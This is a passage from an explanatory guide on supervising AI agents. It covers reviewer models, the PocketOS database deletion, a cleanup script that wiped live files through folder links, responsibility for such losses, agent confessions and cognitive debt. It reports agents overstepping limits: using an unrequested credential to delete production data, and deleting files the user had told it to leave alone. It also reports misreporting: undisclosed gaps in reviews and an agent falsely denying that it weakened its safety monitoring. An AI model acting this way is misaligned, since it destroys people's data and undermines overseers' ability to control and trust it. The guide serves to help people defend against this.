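|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims it found | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were justified | 79% | 91% |
| Claims it let through that were false or unsupported | 9.8% | 3.3% |

The same model did much better with a method to follow, which suggests that users should tell a reviewer what to look for. A user could ask it to list every claim in the report, find the evidence for each in the transcript, and check that the evidence concerns the right file, version and conditions. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the guided check, because the researchers developed the check and labelled the claims it had to find. The check also covers only the report, so it would miss an agent's misreading of the brief if the report accurately described what the agent built.

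A second model reviewing the work can miss defects in the same way as the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested as reviewers. Those agents could usually recognise a planted defect, reporting it 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it. But they often failed to open the files that contained the defects, and when they hadn't read all the relevant lines, they reported the defect only 1.8% of the time.

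Users can check this without judging the review itself. The transcript records which files the reviewer opened, so a short script can compare them with the files it was supposed to read. Giving the reviewer fewer files at a time would probably also help, although some defects are visible only when someone reads several files together. Using subagents is a less complete solution. When the researchers required six of the models to use them, the models were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

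A model's general verdict on quality may also be unreliable. AI judges passed far more freelance projects than human evaluators did, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Yang and colleagues cite research in which model judges treated confident closing language as a sign that a job was complete. It therefore makes sense to give the reviewing model the original brief and the finished work before showing it the agent's report.

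A reviewer model is most useful when it gives a person something they can verify quickly. A user can check a comment like "The refund branch ignores the amount, so this input returns 40 instead of 0" in seconds, but "The code looks correct and well structured" gives them nothing specific to check.

### When finished work piles up

Checking takes longer as agents produce more, and the time per item doesn't fall much. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues were already complaining about the volume of agent-written code in mid-2025. Code output per engineer at Anthropic has risen steeply, which suggests growing pressure on reviewers, but this doesn't show how long changes wait for review or how many are merged unread.

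As a rough calculation, suppose an agent finishes 20 small functions a day and a reviewer has two hours to check them. At 10.8 minutes each, the average for a successful check in *Looks Fine to Me*, the reviewer gets through 11 a day, and after ten working days 90 functions are waiting. At 5.8 minutes each, the average when participants missed the error, the reviewer finishes all 20 in just under two hours. The times in the experiment include prompting the agent and fixing errors, so the real figures would differ, but reviewers would still have an incentive to skim, which clears the queue but lets errors through unnoticed.

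A team can respond by producing less, adding reviewers or checking some work less closely. The last option is reasonable if the team chooses that work deliberately. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what a team accepts, merges, deploys or builds upon. For example, a false report that a security fix is live can leave customers exposed, while a wrong count of pending tasks rarely matters much.

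Teams can also use ordinary programs for some of the checking. A script can confirm that the version running on a server contains the fix, or that a report's totals match the source data, and it works as well on the hundredth change as on the first. That leaves people more time for questions such as whether a refund should reduce the total. If they still don't have enough time, starting fewer agents is safer than approving work that nobody has examined.

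## Limiting and undoing damage

Checking finished work helps only if the user can still fix any mistakes. An agent with access to a live database or a folder of original files can destroy the data faster than the user can read a permission prompt. This happened to two users in 2026, and in both cases the agent had been working on a test copy.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

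1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete storage.
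4. It sent Railway one request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume, with all the production data, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. The backups that Railway kept on the same volume went with it, which left Crane with a copy that was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

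In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms the token, the single request and the lack of any undo. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

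Crane's account is the only source for what happened on his side before the request, including the staging job and the mismatched credential, and for the disruption to his customers.

| Point in the incident | A different setup | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the token | Tokens stored where the agent can't read them | No deletion |
| The token works on production | A token limited to staging | Railway refuses the request |
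| One request deletes the volume | Confirmation by a person outside the agent's session | The person can refuse |
| The deletion takes effect at once | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had | The user cancels the deletion |
| The backups disappear too | A nightly copy with another company | PocketOS loses a day's bookings at most |

The token row is less certain than it looks. Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably including the live service's. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, but apparently not what it can do there. A token limited to production, though narrower than Crane's, could probably still have deleted the production volume.

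Some Railway customers had already encountered the missing delay. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Railway extended the delay to the programming interface after the PocketOS incident.

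### The folder links that led to the real files

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old one first.

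The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that has no contents of its own and redirects to another folder. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, opening the first shows the files in the second. Deleting a junction should remove the link and leave the target folder alone, but the agent's script followed the links and deleted the files in the target folders.

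The script had a safeguard, but press accounts disagree on how it failed. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script avoided symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but didn't treat junctions as links. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that it protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders inside them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. At about 540 files a second, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands.

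The developer used Git, the standard program for keeping earlier versions of code, but Git stores its history in a hidden folder inside the project. The script deleted that folder's stored file contents, the names that point to particular versions, and the log of changes to those names. Git's index, a list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 entries, so the developer could see the names of the missing files but couldn't recover their contents.

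Any of these would have prevented or reversed the loss:

- **A new folder.** The agent could have built the new mirror beside the old one and left the old one for the user to delete.
- **A full copy.** With no links to live folders, clearing the mirror would have removed only the mirror.
- **A sandbox.** If the agent could change files only in the mirror's actual location, the other deletions would have failed.
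- **A trial run.** A script that first listed what it would delete would have shown 55,550 files where the user expected 7,332.
- **A remote copy.** The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub, a site that stores Git projects online, properly.

GitHub, which most commenters recommended, might not have been enough on its own. Git stores only the files someone has told it to track, and the index listed 7,221. The other 41,000 or so lost files must have been Git's internal files or untracked material, such as data. Only an ordinary backup of the whole folder would have restored the untracked files.

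All of these figures come from one Reddit post, which the developer has since deleted. They are arithmetically consistent, and the mechanism is plausible, but no outsider seems to have examined the computer.

Other users have had similar accidents. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac after a command meant for three project folders mistakenly included the path of the home folder, which holds a user's personal files. In July 2026, Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to point the home-folder setting to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

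### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | What it does | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Keep the agent out of systems the job doesn't need | Damage inside the systems it does need |
| Separate environments | Let the agent make mistakes on a copy | Links or tokens that lead from the copy to the original |
| Checkpoints | Restore files to an earlier point in the session | Remote systems, and probably files that a script changes |
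| Backups the agent can't reach | Restore data whatever destroyed it | Work since the last backup, and errors already copied into it |
| Delayed deletion | Gives the user time to cancel | Overwritten data, and losses that nobody notices in time |

PocketOS's agent was working in staging and the developer's agent on a mirror, but neither environment was fully separate, because a token led out of staging and 614 folder links led out of the mirror. Before the job, a user can test the separation by putting a dummy file in the live folder and trying to delete it from the test environment, using the same account and access as the agent. The attempt should fail. This test covers only the routes the user thinks of, so it is likely to miss a forgotten token in an unrelated file.

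Checkpoints are the most convenient safeguard for ordinary mistakes, such as an edit the user doesn't like. But when the agent runs a script, the harness receives only the command that starts it, not a list of the files the script will affect. That is probably why checkpoints do little against a cleanup script that deletes thousands of files. Checkpoints kept on the same computer as the files can also be lost with them.

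Backups have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. An automatically updated copy, such as a synchronised folder, isn't enough, because it can reproduce the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion under management. Replication across regions didn't help, but a backup with another company did. The same newsletter reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, and took Railway offline. A customer with both data and backups at Railway would have lost access to both.

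With nightly backups, a sudden loss destroys half a day's work on average and a full day's at worst. Silent errors are harder to undo. If the treasurer's agent applies a wrong exchange rate to the ledger and someone notices three weeks later, a system that keeps 14 nightly copies will have the error in all of them. Keeping an additional copy each month for a year costs little and preserves a version from before the error. A test restore is also worthwhile, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

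Delayed deletion works because the system only schedules the deletion, which can then be cancelled. As Abdelwahab describes Railway's version, the software marks the volume, works out when the delay ends and deletes the volume then. The delay protects the volume but not the data in it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, by docrocket-mad, a Railway customer had wiped the tables inside a database but the volume stayed in place, so there was no deletion to cancel. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to search its disaster copies in this case too. Railway may well help in such cases, but a provider's emergency copies are a poor substitute for the customer's own backups.

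### Emails, payments and other actions outside the system

Restoring a backup does not retrieve a sent email. If the sales manager's agent sends the customer summary to the wrong department, the recipients will still have the figures even if the manager restores every file on the company's servers. Payments are slightly easier to undo, but this depends on a bank or customer agreeing to return the money.

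Restored data may no longer match the records of outside services. When Crane went back to the three-month-old copy, PocketOS's newer customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. The later recovery presumably shortened the work, but by then the rental firms had spent days entering bookings by hand, and someone would have had to merge these with the recovered ones.

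Actions like these need protection before they happen. An agent can write drafts and leave the user to send them, as with the customer summary. An outbox that holds each message for an hour works like delayed deletion, but only if someone checks it within that hour.

Payments need a limit on the amount. If an agent refunds 300 customers and a wrong formula overpays each of them by $40, the mistake costs $12,000. If the agent has to stop after ten refunds so the user can check them, it costs $400. The limit should be in the payment account or the harness, not in the agent's instructions.

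### The first hour after a loss

The user should first stop the agent and any other agents with the same access. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. It is therefore best to decline the agent's offer to repair the damage until the user knows what is missing. The user should then withdraw the token or password the agent used.

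After an agent deletes files on the user's own computer, it helps to stop using the drive, because new files can overwrite the deleted data. Reddit commenters suggested file-recovery software and Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, but neither is dependable. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* mentions TRIM in its account of the Mac incident. TRIM lets solid-state drives clear deleted data, which leaves little for recovery software to find.

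A user who loses hosted data should look for an undo button and contact the provider at once. Crane reached Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, which probably helped, though an ordinary customer may not get the same attention. The user should restore any recovered data to a separate location first, so that a faulty restore doesn't overwrite the only working copy. The user should also save the transcript, because some harnesses delete old ones automatically.

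### Who was responsible

Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He had put safety rules in the project's configuration and was paying for what he considered the best model available. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but they didn't stop the request. He mainly criticizes Railway for letting any program with a valid token destroy a live database without confirmation. He postponed discussing the model's responsibility.

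Railway says its interface carried out an authenticated request, as it would for any script. Abdelwahab partly blames the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. But Railway also changed its interface within days, and Abdelwahab wrote that destructive actions should be reversible. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware knew of no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

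On the blog of the database-tool company Prisma, Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that tools, not agents, are at fault in such accidents, because people should be able to delegate database work safely. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision; he had left a token where the agent could read it, but did not know what the token could do.

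Madden convincingly explains why the loss was so hard to undo. A delay would have protected PocketOS equally well from an agent, a faulty script or a tired employee, and Railway could add it for every customer at once. The argument is weaker on why the deletion happened. The agent searched for a credential nobody had given it for the job and used it to do something nobody had requested. With a token for a payment service, the same behaviour could have caused a loss that no delay in Railway's software would reverse. Madden's company also sells database tools, so it has an interest in concluding that better tools are the answer.

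In the September case, most Reddit commenters blamed the developer for having no remote copy. The lack of a copy made the loss permanent, but the agent still deleted files he had told it to leave alone. No hosting company was involved, so the responsibility lies between him and Anthropic. Responsibility would be easier to divide if his permission settings were known, since a user who turns off all permission prompts has accepted more risk than one whose automatic checker let the script through.

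Users and their customers bear the loss first, whoever is to blame. Crane consulted lawyers, but a successful claim months later wouldn't have helped a rental firm find Saturday's bookings. Users can't change how a model behaves or how a provider designs its interface, so an independent backup is the most useful thing they can control.

### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, acted without being asked and broken every principle it was given. Crane and many headlines presented this as an admission on the record, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned that some details came from the chatbot itself.

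As with any question about an agent's reasons, the model generated its answer from its context window, which included its rules, the deletion request and a question from an upset user. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever caused the deletion. Suppose the agent was equally likely to have guessed or to have read Railway's documentation and misunderstood it. If it would confess to guessing 95% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, the confession raises the probability that it guessed only from 50% to 53%.

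Parts of the confession can still be useful, because the user can check them against other records.

| What the agent wrote | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a deletion | Read the user's messages |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | Look for the page in the transcript's tool calls |
| It broke a rule against destructive actions | Read the rule |
| It assumed the deletion would affect only staging | No record can settle this |

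The third claim is already doubtful. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a project's history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover what it did, though it arguably violated the rule's spirit. Someone who took the confession at face value might conclude that the model had ignored a clear prohibition, when that prohibition may never have been written down.

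Claude's explanation of the Mac deletion, which Willison quotes, is better evidence because anyone could check it against the log. Claude had read the log and pointed to the home folder at the end of the deletion command. After an accident, "Which command removed these files, and where is it in the log?" is therefore a better question than "Why did you do that?" The developer's agent in September was also useful when it told him to stop and read, because he could look in the folder and confirm the loss.

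Agents can also deny misbehaving, like the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring. OpenAI now publishes cases in which its models misbehave. It released six in September 2026 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*) and four more in October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The number of cases is a poor measure of how much damage agents do, because the company publishes cases even when nobody came to harm. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave either, since it includes only the cases the company has found.

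Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. If a company with its own monitoring can take that long, an ordinary user may well miss a 48-hour window for cancelling a deletion. For a scheduled job, an automatic daily count of files or database entries, with an alert for sharp drops, would catch losses like the two in this section in time to reverse them.

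## Keeping your own understanding of the work

A user can check an agent's work, find nothing wrong and still be unable to explain or change it. Suppose the charity's treasurer has an agent build a workbook that forecasts cash for the coming year. The formulas are right and the totals match the ledger. Then the auditor asks why the forecast counts only 80% of pledged donations, and the treasurer doesn't know. When a large donor asks to pay later, the treasurer can't tell which sheet to change. The treasurer will also find it harder to notice a mistake in next month's update, because they have no expectations of their own to compare it with.

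### Programs as theories

Peter Naur described this problem in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), decades before coding agents existed. He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, and that the program text is secondary. By a theory he meant the knowledge that lets someone do a thing, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the real world and why it is built that way. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

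His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote a good one, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that didn't use features already in the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice, and after about ten years, piecemeal additions had made its original structure useless.

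Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if it still ran and gave useful results. He thought it was impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and that a new team should usually throw the code away and start again. He based this on two cases and a philosophical argument, with no measurements, so "impossible" is probably too strong. But the compiler case is a good reason to doubt that thorough documentation can replace people who know why the work looks as it does.

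### Cognitive debt

In February, Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, connected Naur's idea to AI. Programmers already used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the corresponding loss of understanding in people's minds, and it can build up even when the code is clean. In a follow-up post, Storey defined it as the gap between a system's evolving structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why the system works and can be changed.

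Storey's example is a team of students building a software product over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, they couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The post doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, and the code may well have been messy too, so the case illustrates cognitive debt but is weak evidence that agents cause it.

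The developer Simon Willison describes an experience closer to delegation in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt* (2026). He tried having AI build entire features from prompts, and he didn't review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects, and each new feature became harder to reason about.

Tests don't prevent this kind of loss. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that an agent may change how a program behaves and update hundreds of tests to match. The tests then all pass, but only someone who understands the program can judge whether they should have changed.

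### How much people understood afterwards

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment through Anthropic's fellowship programme that asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Osmani, and the assistant group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

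The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The researchers suspect that developers without AI learned from their mistakes, since the median developer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
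|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

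Apart from the two people at the top, the better groups scored about the same as developers who worked without AI. The groups were very small and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

An agent leaves the user with even less to do than a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code.

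The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers usually call large. With the agent, weaker programmers submitted games as complete as those of stronger ones but understood them less, so a teacher or manager couldn't have told from the finished game who understood it.

The effect on the students' ability to change their code was less clear. They had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot, and those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. The agent group did worse after the researchers adjusted for how complete each game had been at the start, but that adjustment removes a real benefit of the agent, which had given its users a better game to build on. The agent group also wasn't clearly worse at predicting what a change to their code would do.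 At least in a small project, good code seems to have made up for weaker understanding.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants each write one short Java method unaided and another with a chat tool. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third that the participant had never seen.

| Code the participant searched | Planted errors found | Average search time |
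|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Working with the tool saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. Oertel and colleagues conclude that the debt was real but small for tasks of this size. However, participants found fewer errors in the AI-assisted code, and they searched in the same session as they programmed. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. That advantage would probably shrink as people forgot their own code.

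There is much less evidence about office work. The nearest is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which experts and novices used AI to analyse data and produce notebooks, documents that combine code, results and notes. One novice pasted in prompts, skimmed the output and finished the whole notebook, but scored 0% on understanding. Another spent the session asking questions, finished almost nothing, and still got only one of the five understanding questions right. These two novices are extreme cases. Experts tended to explore the data themselves before delegating.

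Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier experiment on office writing, including performance reviews and welcome emails. AI improved the texts, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks that people did alone. That finding concerns general skill, whereas the treasurer lacks knowledge of one particular workbook, and a person can lose either without the other.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the skills it needs

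Mitchell and colleagues argue that these losses make each other worse, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants that mostly ran themselves while a person watched. According to Haldar's summary of the paper in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, automation takes over the easy, regular parts of the job and leaves the operator with rare emergencies. The operator then has to handle them with little recent practice.

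Evidence about agents directly supports only some steps of the argument.

| Step | Main evidence | What people were working with |
|---|---|---|
| People who delegate know less about the result | Balepur and colleagues | A coding agent, for under an hour |
| Their skills decline or never develop | Shen and Tamkin, and studies of puzzles and programming contests | Mostly chat assistants and other AI help |
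| They lose track of the system and struggle to take over | Bainbridge and later research on automation, plus interviews with developers | Industrial and other automation; coding agents in the interviews |
| They approve more without looking | Anthropic's test of permission prompts | A coding agent |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Research on chatbots that flatter users | Chatbots; untested for agents |

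The argument depends mostly on the second step, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to two elite competitions. Neither study tested whether people became worse at supervising AI.

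The comparison with industrial plants also fits some kinds of delegation better than others. A plant operator has to react while the process is running, but a programmer reviewing a finished change can take an hour, look things up or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's irony therefore applies most strongly to agents that act on live systems, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and less to agents that prepare drafts.

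Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. To show whether supervisors catch fewer mistakes over time, a study would have to follow the same people for months.

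The argument also matters for law, because the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against relying on the system too much, and override it. Most delegated programming and office work probably falls outside this class. Where the rules do apply, they depend on skills that someone has to build and maintain. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks do little to address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements. An overseer who was qualified when appointed could be much less capable two years later, without any change in the company's records.

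### When it is reasonable not to understand

Nobody understands every part of a large system. Storey herself writes that a program's theory is usually spread in fragments across many people. Haldar notes he can't write an app while keeping the compiler, the operating system and the processor in his head. A good abstraction lets people safely forget the details beneath it, and he thinks the useful aim is to understand the right layer for the decision at hand.

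This is a good reply to anyone who demands that users read every line. But when a programmer doesn't understand a compiler, other people do, and they maintain it. If an agent writes a company's billing system and nobody studies the code, there may be nobody who understands it. Haldar also concedes that most agent-written code can't yet be treated like a compiler's output, though he thinks the code for some kinds of app already can be.

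He also objects to the word "debt", because people borrow deliberately and often sensibly. A start-up that needs to test whether anyone wants its product may be right to ship code nobody has read, much as a family takes out a mortgage. He calls this leverage, which increases both gains and losses. Oertel and colleagues' results support him for small tasks, where the time saved far exceeded the extra search time.

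The comparison with a mortgage works less well when a team takes on cognitive debt without deciding to. Osmani argues that this debt builds up through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another change was waiting. Unlike a family with a mortgage, a team may not know how much it owes until it needs to change something quickly. Taking on cognitive debt therefore makes most sense for short-lived work, such as a prototype or a script for one afternoon's analysis.

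Agents can also explain the work. This weakens Naur's claim that nobody can revive a dead program, since an agent can keep answering questions about unfamiliar code. In the treasurer's workbook, it can find every formula that uses the 80% figure. But without a record of where the figure came from, the agent's explanation for choosing it is no more reliable than its other accounts of its own choices.

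### Comparing the remedies

Practitioners have suggested many remedies, but few have been tested. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources by Tavantzis and colleagues, concludes that researchers still need to evaluate how well the proposed practices work in real settings.

| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing key designs by hand | People found more errors in code they had written themselves | Slower, and the studies tested whole pieces of code, not designs |
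| Limiting daily output | People understood shorter agent-written code better | No trial of a limit, and it gives up some of the speed |
| Asking for explanations | Several experiments, with mixed results | A user can read an explanation without taking it in |
| Explaining a change before accepting it | People who reviewed each file understood more | No direct test, and easy to skip when busy |

Users who write the design by hand spend their effort on the decisions that are hardest to recover later. The treasurer could choose the workbook's sheets and decide how to treat pledges, then leave the formulas to the agent. The agent can also criticise the user's draft design. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one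 standard deviation. Empathic communication is a very different skill from designing a workbook, but there too the person did the work and the AI gave feedback.

The evidence is weakest for limiting daily output. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already asked for smaller pieces of code at a time, and in the game experiment, students whose agents had written fewer lines understood their code better. Neither finding shows that a limit would help. A cap on lines or jobs is also crude, because a user can understand ten routine changes but misunderstand a small one. It would make more sense to fully understand one important change before starting the next.

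Researchers have studied explanations the most. In a trial of about 1,000 high-school students that Fan describes, access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts. Fan cautions that the trials she reviewed randomly assigned which version of the AI people received, not how they used it.

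The game experiment found the opposite. The six students who asked the agent to explain their project scored lowest on understanding, at 64%, while nine who phrased their requests in terms of the code scored 74%. This may be because requests such as "explain the whole project" produce a long text to skim, while the successful users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment asked about things they had noticed they didn't understand. A user is therefore probably better off asking "Why 80%, and where did that figure come from?" than "How does this workbook work?"

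Users can explain a change themselves before accepting it, instead of having the agent explain it. Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The closest evidence comes from the game experiment, where seven students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on understanding and six who accepted changes automatically scored 62%. The seven were also better programmers to begin with, and they still scored below the average of students who had written their own code.

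The method is still attractive because it takes little effort and can expose a false sense of understanding. The treasurer could close the agent's report, write two sentences about what the workbook does with pledges, and predict the effect of one change. If a donor moves a $10,000 pledge from June to September, the forecast balance should be $8,000 lower in June, July and August and then recover. If the workbook shows something else, either the treasurer has misunderstood it or it contains an error, and either is worth discovering before the audit.

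These habits don't maintain a skill that the user never practises. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their usual tasks without AI, but this may be hard to keep up voluntarily. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The participants were paid online workers in a hurry, but many employees near a deadline are also in a hurry. A fixed arrangement, such as closing one month's accounts by hand each quarter, is probably easier to stick to than a general intention to use AI less.

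For work that will last, Storey also recommends documenting why something changed as well as what changed. For example, a note beside the 80% could say that donors paid about four fifths of their pledges over the past three years. The note takes a minute to write and gives the next treasurer or agent a reason they couldn't work out from the formula.

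## Working out whether delegation saved time

Notes like the treasurer's take little time, but the larger costs of delegating are easy to overlook because they are spread over the whole job. Delegation saves time when the following sum comes to less than the time the job takes by hand:

briefing + supervision + review + (chance of redoing the job × time to do it by hand)

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and the user redoes it from scratch whenever they review the agent's result and find it unusable.

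| Minutes per job, on average | User redoes 30% of jobs | User redoes 45% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 10 | 10 |
| Supervision | 5 | 5 |
| Review | 20 | 20 |
| Redoing | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 53 | 62 |

On average, the user saves seven minutes per job in the first case and loses two in the second. Delegation breaks even at a redo rate of about 42%. In the first case, seven in ten jobs take 35 minutes and the other three take 95, for an average of 53. A user who mostly remembers the 35-minute jobs will overestimate the saving.

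The sum leaves out the agent's running time because the user can do something else meanwhile. It also assumes that a bad result is worthless. If the user can repair it in 15 minutes, the second case takes the user about 42 minutes instead of 62.

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues did the same calculation for 220 GDPval tasks, leaving out the time spent briefing the model. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its result only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, a task takes about 360 minutes on average, including review, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. The same process with GPT-4o was slower than working alone.

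Today's models would presumably need fewer redos. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that 109 minutes of review limits the speedup to about 3.7 times, even if the agent is instant and never wrong. With a very good agent, making the result easier to check would save more time than improving the agent further.

### What a shorter review hides

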